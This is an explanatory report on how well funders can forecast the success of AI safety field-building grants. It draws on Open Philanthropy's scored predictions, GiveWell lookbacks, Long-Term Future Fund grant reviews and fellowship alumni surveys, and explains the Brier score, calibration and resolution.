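# Can funders forecast which AI safety field-building projects will succeed?

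## What would count as a successful forecast of a field-building project?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Field-building enlarges or strengthens a field without directly producing its main results. It includes teaching newcomers, finding them mentors, paying people while they change careers, running events and starting organisations. For example, a grant to study how a language model represents facts funds research, while a grant for a summer school where physicists learn to do such studies funds field-building.

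A funder has to decide whether to pay for a summer school before seeing its results. That decision implies a forecast, even if the funder never writes down a probability. To judge the forecast later, the funder needs a definition of success and a way to score a probability against the outcome.

### What funders pay for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder and calls field-building "capacity-building". Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers courses and fellowships, conferences, local and professional groups, newsletters and videos, career advice, and shared offices. Coefficient Giving distinguishes this from "object-level" work such as technical research, though it admits the line is fuzzy. For example, it would probably turn down an academic lab that wanted general research money, but might fund a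 mentoring scheme at the same lab.

Other funders are much smaller. According to its parent organisation, EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was a little over $40,000. The fund is now closing, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and expects its grants to typically be below $150,000. Some of the old fund's managers are moving to Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors share evaluators and split the cost of projects they all like. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* puts the platform's expected first round at $15 million to $25 million, with the technology billionaires Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the donors.

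Much more funding for AI safety may be on its way. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) noted in November that Anthropic had since gone public. Only some of that money will go to AI safety, but EA Funds expects the shortage to shift from money to organisations able to spend it. Funders would then support more people and projects with no track record.

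A typical grant pays for several months of someone's time. MATS, for example, is a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London. Its ten-week autumn 2026 programme offered each fellow a mentor, housing, meals, $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. MATS reports that over 80% of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. Training programmes of this kind are expensive by the field's standards. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of about $1.04 million in January 2025 to ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI alignment.

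Individual career grants are simpler. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for things like a master's degree, an unpaid internship or half a year of independent study. One recipient, Bryce Cai, had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a biology software startup. His grant covered three to six months of living expenses while he moved into technical AI safety.

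New organisations often start with very little money. The funding platform Manifund lists $12,000 of seed funding in April 2025 for AI Governance Exchange, a project focused on China and AI safety. It also lists grants of $100,000 and $50,000 to Lyptus Research in April 2026 as bridge funding, which keeps a group going until a larger grant arrives.

### Four levels of success

A field-building project can succeed at four levels, so whether Cai's grant succeeded depends on the level used to judge it. The table below illustrates the levels with an invented fellowship for 20 people.

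| Level | A question to forecast | When the funder finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery: the project does what it promised | Will the fellowship run on schedule with at least 18 fellows? | When the programme ends |
| Output: participants produce work or take jobs | Will at least half the fellows work in AI safety a year later? | After a year or two, if the fellows reply |
| Use: outsiders use the work | Will an AI developer or a government adopt something a fellow made? | After several years |
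| Difference made: the field is better off than it would have been without the grant | Would the same people have done the same work anyway? | Never directly |

It is easy to check whether a project delivered what it proposed. For example, GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, ran a fellowship from January to April 2026, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents the fellows' projects. By comparing a page like that with the original application, a funder can answer most questions about delivery in an afternoon.

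Output is harder to measure because someone has to trace people after they leave and decide which jobs count. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. When recruiting for summer 2026, it said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. The two figures cover different groups and describe the work slightly differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that outcomes got worse. A forecast of "at least 78% of alumni in the field" could therefore come out true or false depending on which alumni and jobs its wording covered.

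Survey results also depend on who answers. An unsigned analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, draws on a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, roughly a quarter of the 446 fellows that MATS counted in its summer 2026 call. According to the analysis, alumni chose whether to take part, and the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful ones. A funder who used that survey to resolve forecasts would score optimistic forecasters too favourably.

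Timing is a serious problem when success is measured by outsiders' use of a project's work. MATS counted more than 7,400 citations of its fellows' papers in its summer 2026 call, and was reporting more than 17,000 by the time applications for winter 2027 had closed. Some of the growth comes from new papers, but anyone who had judged the programme at the earlier date would have seen less than half the citations. These totals also don't separate citations by outsiders from fellows' citations of one another.

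Credit is also hard to divide. Alexandra Souly took an online course from BlueDot (itself a Coefficient Giving grantee), won a career grant for a master's degree in London, and interned at Berkeley, where she co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of whether people can trick language models into giving harmful answers. Each step probably helped, and no one knows how much of the credit for StrongREJECT belongs to the grant.

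Nobody can observe the difference a grant made, because nobody can see what would have happened without it, so funders rely on testimony. Cai estimates that without his grant he would have moved into AI safety several months later. The chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told MATS that his organisation "almost certainly would not have happened" without the fellowship. He is better placed to know than most and may well be right, but as a grateful alumnus and a mentor in the programme, he may also be biased in its favour.

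Grantmakers can remain unsure of a grant's value even after seeing how the project has performed. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported on 327 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out between January 2022 and April 2023. One was $200,000 for three founders to build Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money. By June 2023 Zhang, who had recommended the grant, thought the team was performing at or moderately above expectations. But he had grown "more confused about the total impact or value of this grant", partly because funding for such projects had become scarcer, so spending $200,000 meant giving up more elsewhere. Manifold is a software startup, but the value of a fellowship should be at least as hard to judge, because its effects are spread across dozens of careers.

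A project can also succeed at one level and fail at another. Cai had planned to spend his grant on introductory projects in AI safety research, but dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. There he built a test of how well AI agents can design proteins, and SecureBio then hired him full-time. A forecast of success would have been right about output but wrong about delivery, read strictly.

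Forecasts about grants usually concern delivery and output, because those questions can be answered during the grant or soon after. Even so, it takes work to write questions that somebody can later settle. Open Philanthropy was attaching probabilities to some of its grants by 2016, but Muehlhauser (2016) conceded in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that it had not made much effort to ensure that anyone could measure the results. Funders, however, mostly care about use and difference made. All 20 fellows in the invented programme could find jobs in AI safety, and every forecast could come true, but the grant could still have been a waste if the same 20 people would have taken those jobs anyway.

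### How to score a forecast

Even when a question has a clear answer and a deadline, one outcome is not enough to judge a forecaster. Someone who gave a project a 70% chance of success may have been right to do so even if it failed. Over many forecasts, the funder can assess two qualities.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the projects they give a 70% chance of success will succeed. Most people without training are overconfident. In Muehlhauser's example, only 70% of the statements people make with 90% confidence turn out to be true. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate the projects that succeed from those that fail.

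The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given for project i, and yᵢ is 1 if the project succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

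The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into parts, and the split is now standard practice for checking forecasts, as Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, notes. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²
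- resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (oₖ − b)²
- uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Group k contains nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, and a share oₖ of its projects succeeded. The base rate, b, is the share of all the projects that succeeded. Calibration error makes the score worse, and resolution makes it better. Uncertainty depends on the base rate, not on the forecaster. It is largest when half the projects succeed and zero when all of them do.

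In an invented example, five of ten grants succeed. Ada gives every grant a 50% chance of success. Ben gives five of them a 70% chance and the other five a 30% chance. Four of the grants he put at 70% succeed, as does one he put at 30%.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.80 |

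Ada is perfectly calibrated, since she said 50% and half the grants succeeded. But her forecasts don't help a funder with money for only five of the ten decide which five to pick, and choosing at random would get 2.5 successes on average. Ben is slightly miscalibrated, since the grants he put at 70% succeeded 80% of the time and those he put at 30% succeeded 20% of the time. A funder who backs his top five gets four successes.

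AUC, in the last row, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The ten grants make 25 pairs of one success and one failure. Ben rated the success higher in 16 pairs, the same in eight and lower in one, so his AUC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80. If he had said 99% and 1% instead of 70% and 30%, his AUC would have been the same, but his Brier score would have worsened to about 0.20.

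A forecaster can therefore rank well and still state poor probabilities. *brier*, an entry in the manual for the statistics program Stata, includes an example in which a pundit forecasts 20 basketball games. The pundit ranks the games very well, with an AUC of 0.88, but gives the team an average 48% chance of winning when it won 65% of them. Ranking may be all that matters to a funder choosing among many applications with a fixed budget. Calibration also matters to a funder who backs any project with at least, say, a 75% chance of success. That funder would have rejected Ben's best group, which deserved the money, because he stated a 70% chance.

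Ten grants are far too few to prove that Ben has any skill. Someone who split the ten into two halves at random would put at least four of the successes in the top half about one time in ten. Larger samples help, but the parts of the score still need careful interpretation. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* reports that computing these parts from a sample overestimates how well the forecaster could do after correcting any miscalibration.

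What should Ben's 0.17 be compared with? The natural yardstick is the uncertainty term, which *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* explains as the score of a judge who simply states the base rate every time. In the example that is 0.25, and Ben beats it. If nine projects in ten succeed, though, always saying 90% scores 0.09, and a forecaster with an impressive-looking 0.12 has done worse than someone who never read an application. (In real life the judge has to estimate the base rate from earlier projects, so the yardstick is a little less strict than it looks in hindsight.)

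This matters for field-building because anyone can score well on easy questions. If nearly all grantees deliver what they promised, forecasts of delivery will score well, but funders will learn little from them. Forecasts of rare successes have the same problem. EA Funds expects most of its new fund's grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. If one grant in 20 is a large success, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores below 0.05 without identifying any of the successes.

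A forecast helps a funder only if it beats the base rate and could change a decision. For example, a funder who would back any project with more than a 30% chance of success would fund an applicant whether the chance was 60% or 80%, so a forecast that corrected the estimate from 60% to 80% wouldn't help.

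## How accurate have grantmakers' own forecasts been?

No funder appears to have published scored forecasts for AI safety field-building grants. The best substitute comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose staff gave probabilities for predictions about many of their grants. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, compared 743 of those predictions with what happened. They came from across Open Philanthropy's cause areas, on subjects as different as cage-free eggs and COVID-19 vaccines. Staff were well calibrated overall, but much weaker at telling which predictions would come true.

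### How staff made and scored their predictions

At Open Philanthropy, a grant investigator studied each proposal and wrote an internal document recommending the grant. The document had an optional section where the investigator could predict events, giving a probability and a date for each. After the grant was approved, the predictions went into a database.

Investigators usually scored their own predictions as true, false or not assessed. They did this while reviewing how a grant had gone if it came up for renewal, and otherwise after the predictions came due. Each investigator and each cause-area team could then see in the database how their probabilities compared with the results.

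Typical predictions included:

- a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018
- a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts and support staff within three months, and two or three senior associates and a communications person within six to nine months
- an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant
- a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider the grantee's work "very good" after two years

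The first forecast is easy to check. The second combines several predictions, and it is unclear how to score it if the grantee hires the analysts but only one senior associate. The third depends partly on the forecaster, who may later help decide whether to renew the grant. None of the four forecasts addresses whether the grantee would have done the same work without the money.

Some forecasting questions could be used almost unchanged for a field-building grant, such as one to a new AI safety hub. In his talk *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Prieto (2022) showed example forecasts about his host, the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford: an 80% chance that it would hire at least two postdocs, a 60% chance that it would publish at least three papers on population ethics, and a 40% chance that it would run a workshop on forecasting existential risks. The institute did run that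 workshop, and Prieto gave his talk there.

### Good calibration, low resolution

By 16 March 2022, Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,448 were not yet due and 57 had no end date, which left 1,345 ready for scoring. Investigators had marked 382 of those true and 361 false, while 115 were "not assessed" and 487 were overdue. The counts below come from Open Philanthropy, and the percentages are calculated from them.

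| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The mean Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Prieto broke the score into its three parts:

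0.217 = 0.004 (calibration error) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty)

A calibration error of 0.004 means that the stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points. Part of that difference is due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.002 with 743 predictions sorted into ten groups. Removing the whole error would only have improved the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.213.

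The weak part of the investigators' forecasts was resolution, which reached about 15% of its maximum here of 0.25. The forecasts still contained some information, since 68% of the predictions they rated above 50% came true, compared with 35% of the rest. The counts in the table give an AUC of about 0.71, less than halfway from guessing (0.5) to a perfect ranking (1).

Even that figure may overstate the investigators' ability to judge grants, because it measures how well they ranked predictions rather than grants. Suppose an investigator gives every grantee an 80% chance of hiring two people and a 30% chance of hiring five. The forecasts could show decent resolution even if the investigator has no idea which grantees are better. The published counts don't link predictions to grants, so outsiders can't separate skill at judging grantees from skill at judging which outcomes are more likely.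 The counts also exclude rejected applicants, who might have done better or worse than those who were funded.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's internal guide to forecasting, offered an explanation for the gap between calibration and resolution. People can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but they have to gather information about each case to tell successes from failures. Prieto noted that most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes. The investigators had already studied the grants, but they did little extra work on the probabilities. It is unclear how much an hour per question would have improved their forecasts, and Prieto was unsure that the improvement would justify the time.

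The choice of questions may also have lowered resolution. Investigators have little reason to record forecasts about outcomes they consider nearly certain, and 59% of their probabilities fell between 30% and 70%. If they picked the questions they found hardest, a low resolution score is weaker evidence of poor judgement.

Open Philanthropy's accuracy is hard to judge by comparison with other forecasters. It noted that untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, while the community on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. Both groups answered different questions and could update their forecasts as news came in, whereas Open Philanthropy's investigators forecast once. Muehlhauser (2019) pointed out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that weather forecasters may score better than people who forecast new social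 movements simply because weather is easier to forecast. A fair test would have someone else forecast the same questions, perhaps after reading only a one-line description of each grant, but Open Philanthropy had only one forecast per question.

Prieto also found no sign that the organisation's forecasts were becoming more accurate over time, although many staff had done several hours of calibration training.

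### How overconfident were the near-certain predictions?

The review's main criticism of investigators' calibration concerned predictions above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time. But there were only eight of them, five true and three false. (A prediction of exactly 90% falls in the group below, which did much better.)

Eight predictions are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Open Philanthropy calculated its 90% credible intervals by assuming that every success rate was equally likely, then updating on the results. For five successes and three failures, this method gives a range of about 35% to 83%. A standard exact 95% confidence interval is wider, from about 24% to 91%.

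There is still some evidence that these investigators were overconfident. If each of the eight predictions had a 90% chance of coming true, three or more would fail only about 4% of the time. But the worst of ten groups will often look unusual just by chance. The eight predictions may also not be independent, since one delayed project could have made several of them fail.

The rest of the table also suggests, though more weakly, that investigators' probabilities were slightly too extreme. Events they put at 10–20% happened 24% of the time, and those they put at 70–80% happened 69% of the time. These data give a funder reason to be wary when a colleague is 95% sure that a fellowship will meet its targets, but they don't show whether to treat that as 85% or 65%.

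### Why long-range predictions did no worse

Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon, although forecasts usually get worse over longer horizons. About half the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years or more.

The likely reason is that investigators chose their own questions. They could ask about almost anything in the near future, since much of the relevant information was already available, but they may have skipped questions about the distant future that looked too uncertain to forecast.

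Results from other forecasting projects fit this explanation. In the Good Judgment Project, where other people set the questions, accuracy fell as the horizon grew. Philip Tetlock also set the questions in his study of political experts, and their accuracy declined towards chance about five years out, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed. On PredictionBook, where users choose what to forecast, scores tended to be better for longer horizons.

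A long horizon can also reflect a slow process with few steps. For example, an investigator may predict that a research project will find a particular result. If the research takes four years instead of two, the result isn't necessarily harder to predict.

Field-building funders often can't limit their long-range forecasts to easy questions, because they need to know whether fellows will still work in AI safety in five years, or whether a new organisation will survive its founder's departure. Open Philanthropy's results give little reason to expect these forecasts to be as accurate as forecasts about next year's hiring. Prieto also stressed that he formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data, so the finding about forecast horizons still needs an independent test.

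### Self-scoring and missing scores

The investigator who made a prediction usually also decided whether it had come true. Prieto warned that investigators might choose easy-to-predict events or resolve ambiguous cases in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. In his talk he said he was "very scared of Goodhart's Law", the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

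Modestly generous scoring could account for the investigators' entire advantage over always saying 50%. Suppose they gave some events a 70% chance and wrongly marked them as having happened. Correcting each mistake would raise that prediction's squared error from 0.09 to 0.49. About 61 corrections, or 8% of the scored predictions, would raise the average to 0.25, which is the score for always saying 50%. There is no evidence that the investigators made that many mistakes, but there was also no outside check that would have caught them.

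Investigators also depended on grantees for much of their information, and grantees can be wrong about their own results. GiveWell, which recommends grants to global health charities, describes an example in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). One of its grants paid the charity Evidence Action to install chlorine dispensers at water points in Africa, and GiveWell had assumed that about half the people nearby would use them. Evidence Action's routine monitoring gave no sign of a serious problem, but a separate study in Kenya found much lower use, so both organisations commissioned independent checks. GiveWell now thinks that only about a third of the expected number treated their water. It mostly blames monitoring staff who didn't follow the written procedure, for instance when choosing households or reading the chlorine tests.

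Fellowships' alumni surveys carry a similar risk. An investigator who scored predictions from a skewed survey would repeat its errors, however honest the scoring.

A separate problem is that investigators had not scored 487 overdue predictions, 36% of those ready for scoring. If these had averaged a Brier score of 0.25, the combined score would have been about 0.230, and the advantage over always predicting 50% would have shrunk by about two-fifths. They would have had to average about 0.30 to eliminate the advantage, which is possible but would make them much worse than the predictions investigators did score.

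It's hard to guess how the missing scores would change the results. Many were for active grants, because Open Philanthropy didn't ask for scores until a grant was up for possible renewal. Grants that are still running may have gone better than grants that ended, in which case a larger share of the unscored predictions came true and investigators were less overconfident than they appear. But busy investigators might also put off scoring predictions that went badly, which would have the opposite effect.

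The 115 predictions marked "not assessed" went unscored for different reasons. Some were too vague or would have taken too long to check. Others depended on a condition that never occurred or concerned grants that never went ahead. Omitting vague predictions could hide failures, but omitting predictions about cancelled grants is harmless. Open Philanthropy had no systematic data on how common each reason was.

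### Do the results carry over to AI safety field-building?

The published review gives no separate figures for AI safety or capacity-building grants. Coefficient Giving could probably produce them, since its database already grouped predictions by team. But there might be too few predictions to estimate the success rate precisely. If 30 of 50 scored predictions about field-building came true, for example, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%.

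The sample also leans towards large grants. Prieto reported roughly one prediction for every $1 million granted, and larger grants tended to have more predictions. Forecasting the outcome of a $40,000 career-change grant is a different task, because it may depend on one person's health, family or next job offer, whereas an established organisation has colleagues who can take over if an employee leaves.

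Open Philanthropy's results are a reasonable starting point for questions about delivery, such as whether a grantee will hire two people or run a workshop by July, because these questions are much the same in AI safety as elsewhere. A field-building funder who makes quick forecasts of this kind should expect decent calibration but only modest resolution. The results are a weaker guide to the accuracy of forecasts about whether participants will do useful research years later, and no guide to the accuracy of forecasts about how many would have entered the field anyway.

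More recent figures don't seem to be public. Open Philanthropy hired someone in August 2023 to lead its forecasting grants and internal forecasting. After closing its Forecasting Fund at the end of March 2026, Coefficient Giving still described its grantmakers on the fund's page as often making probabilistic predictions, but it did not report there how accurate those predictions were.

### What other funders have found

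GiveWell was experimenting with numerical forecasts but had not decided how often to revisit them (GiveWell 2017). It published its first broad check seven years later, in *Making Predictions about Our Grants*. Of 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. Unlikely events happened slightly more often than forecast, and likely events slightly less often. For example, forecasts in the 10–20% range averaged 17%, but 25% of those events occurred. Open Philanthropy's forecasts show the same mild overconfidence. GiveWell did not publish a Brier score or a measure of resolution, so we can't tell from its figures whether its researchers were better than Open Philanthropy's at separating successes from failures.

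GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that the chlorine dispensers would still look at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers by April 2023. It couldn't score the forecast because it didn't have enough new data by then to update its estimate.

More recently, GiveWell has gone back to individual grants and compared its original estimates of their impact with new ones. It calls these reviews "lookbacks". They cover the question that Open Philanthropy's predictions mostly avoided, which is how much difference a grant made. The results show how large the errors can be:

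| Grant | Original estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, cash for childhood vaccination in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |

New Incentives did better because its cost per child fell from about $40 to about $20, according to GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025). Part of the saving probably came from the falling value of Nigeria's currency, which had little to do with the charity's quality. The vitamin A programme did worse because fewer children were deficient than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received supplements anyway. Field-building funders can similarly underestimate how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

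Later lookbacks were just as varied. The dispensers fell far short, while GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reported that a flour-fortification grant had been far more cost-effective than expected. Two other grants, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo and pneumonia treatment in Tanzania, were about as cost-effective as forecast. GiveWell did not choose these grants at random, so they don't give a reliable average error. The later estimates can also be wrong. Twelve days after publishing its first two lookbacks, GiveWell found a mistake and raised its estimate of deaths averted by all its New Incentives funding from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

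The pneumonia grant is the most like field-building, because it paid an organisation to help a government do something the government already wanted to do. The share of health facilities stocking the antibiotic amoxicillin rose from about 50% to 90%. To estimate how much would have changed anyway, GiveWell looked at medicines outside the programme and found that their supply had also risen, but more slowly. Its researchers still found it hard to be confident about the grant's effect. Estimates of a fellowship's impact are likely to be even less certain, because health funders have drug surveys and randomised trials to work from.

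A small experiment in 2023 tested forecasts backed by money. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), and the prediction-market company Manifold let investors buy shares in 18 projects related to forecasting. About six months later, five judges decided what each project was worth, and the organisers bought the shares at the median valuation. The price investors paid was therefore a forecast of the judges' median valuation.

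The investors' forecasts were poor. *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that they spent $33,220 on projects that the judges valued at $21,125. Only one of the 18 projects made a profit, or three counting the two that the organisers especially liked and chose to pay extra for. The judges struggled to see why the most heavily funded project, which received $8,000, was useful. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of prediction-market odds, because its creator had valued it at $20,000. The judges valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most valuable project in the round.

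The biggest winner was, in effect, a field-building project. A teacher at the University of Maryland planned workshops on rationality and effective altruism for about ten students, and 60 came. An investor had bought the whole project for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. Alexander also made a rough estimate of $100,000, assuming that 5% of the students would become committed to the cause, that half of those would have found it anyway, and that two of the remaining four would each produce $100,000 of charitable value. Small changes to those guesses would change the result a lot. The investor clearly underestimated turnout, but how much he underestimated the project's value depends on which valuation you accept.

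The judges also disagreed widely about an attempt to fund Indian journalism through a similar market. One valued it at $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. Austin Chen, in *Austin's Scores*, said someone could persuade him to double or halve any of his valuations. Chen was an investor as well as a judge, and he thought the investors, himself included, were "not very" good at picking winners. He had initially dismissed two of the three projects he later considered most valuable. Eighteen tiny projects are too small a sample to reject this kind of market, but they show that a forecast can be wrong because the judges' verdict is noisy, even when the forecaster understands the project well.

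Alexander's ordinary grants programme, ACX Grants, has followed its projects for longer. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers two rounds worth about $3 million in total, mostly in the grantees' own words. It contains no scored probabilities, and many grantees had not replied. Alexander recalled that when he had doubted how a clever idea would produce results, he had almost always been right. That could be foresight, but people easily misremember their doubts once they know the outcome. One grant helped an anonymous applicant interview for a professorship, and the applicant now leads AI safety research at a university. Without a probability written down beforehand, that success can't be used to judge Alexander's forecasting, but it can be included in a base rate for similar grants.

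## How often have past AI safety field-building projects succeeded?

Few people in AI safety have counted failures as well as successes, which is necessary for estimating a base rate. The most useful count of grants covers 23 from the Long-Term Future Fund, of which 11 did at least as well as expected. Training programmes publish more numbers, but these describe participants rather than projects. Several fellowships report that around 80% of their alumni work in AI safety, compared with 36% for a large introductory course. Perhaps 5–10% of participants plausibly entered the field because of a course or camp.

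It would help a funder considering a new fellowship to know how many of the last 50 new fellowships succeeded, but nobody seems to have published that figure. An 80% placement rate measures how participants fared at one programme that lasted long enough to report it, not the share of fellowships that succeed.

### What became of 28 Long-Term Future Fund grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) reviews the outcomes of grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The fund's earlier grants had mostly gone to established organisations, with little public explanation. The grants in these two rounds were more speculative and came with fuller write-ups, and the grantees had at least two years to produce something before the review.

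Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. For each of the other 23, he briefly searched Google and two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and graded what he found against expectations. He deliberately kept the evaluation quick, and he contacted few people.

| Grade | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 |
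| As successful as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 (13%) | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% but didn't show how he reached that estimate. Of the graded grants, 48% received one of the top two grades, and those grants account for 41% of the money. Counting the five ungraded grants as failures would lower the share of successful grants to 39%.

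The six grants with very little information matter more than the choice of formula, since they received more than a third of the money. If all six failed, the success rate among the 23 grants was 48%, and if all six succeeded, it was 74%. Sempere was at first inclined to count a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Chance adds more uncertainty, because 11 successes out of 23 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 30% to 70%.

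The grades also depend on expectations. Sempere published two assessments in full. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere graded this "more successful than expected", but noted that the videos' real value depends on whether they lead viewers to become researchers or donors, which is hard to measure. The other covers a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. According to its organiser, the grant kept it running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere graded it "as successful as expected" because the case for its impact looked much the same as it had three years earlier,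 so a grant can count as a success without anyone having learned whether the original case for it was right.

Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, but he gave no numbers. His method may exaggerate the difference, because people with a track record often have a website or a following that makes their later work easier to find. He thought the pattern pointed to a system in which people start a project unpaid and get funding once they have shown they can do it. He added that this has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work for free.

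### MATS and the alumni who didn't reply

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% said they were working on alignment: 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers. But only 46% of alumni replied. Simple arithmetic shows how much the missing answers could change the result:

- If no non-respondent works in the field, the share is 0.46 × 0.78 = 0.36, or 36%.
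- If every non-respondent does, the share is 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90, or 90%.

That range is about 56 to 141 of the 157 alumni, and neither extreme is likely. The true share is probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left alignment have less reason to fill in a survey from an alignment fellowship. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work in the field, the share would be 57%.

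The 78% also includes independent research, which can range from work funded by a year's grant to unpaid work between job applications. A funder who counts only jobs and internships would start from 49%, with a possible range of 23% to 77%.

MATS got a lower figure when it followed up with fellows from its 2024 extension, which gave them four more months to continue their research. These fellows had passed a second selection, which accepted 36 of 50 applicants. About five months after the extension ended, MATS reached 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were taking a PhD. Half the group is missing from this follow-up too, so the full-time share among all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

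MATS gave no sample size or method for the more recent figure of about 80%, which it used to recruit for summer 2026. In another notice for the same programme, MATS applied the figure only to alumni who graduated before 2025. Someone who read only the first notice would reasonably have assumed that the figure covered all 446 fellows.

The 2025 alumni survey doesn't settle the question, because its reported results are inconsistent. *Where do MATS alumni go?* gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more in its summary, but its table shows 83–100% for every cohort. The table also places 94% of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort at an AI safety organisation and 100% of them at a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models). Unless nearly all of them had two employers or the categories overlap almost completely, the coding contains an error.

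In an outside count, *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. He produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement about which jobs counted, and called it directional. He also estimated that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. If they cover a third, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 27% to 93%.

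An outsider got the same answer as MATS, which is somewhat reassuring. But both counts may be biased in the same way, because people who have left AI safety have less reason to keep an AI safety fellowship on their profiles. Clay found 218 MATS profiles, about half the number of fellows that MATS reports.

### Other training programmes

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an outside firm, Arb Research, to assess it. Arb's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* is unusual in trying to count people who would not have entered the field without the camp. Only 24 of 249 participants answered the survey, so Arb also traced the careers of 101 people from three past camps, whether or not they had replied.

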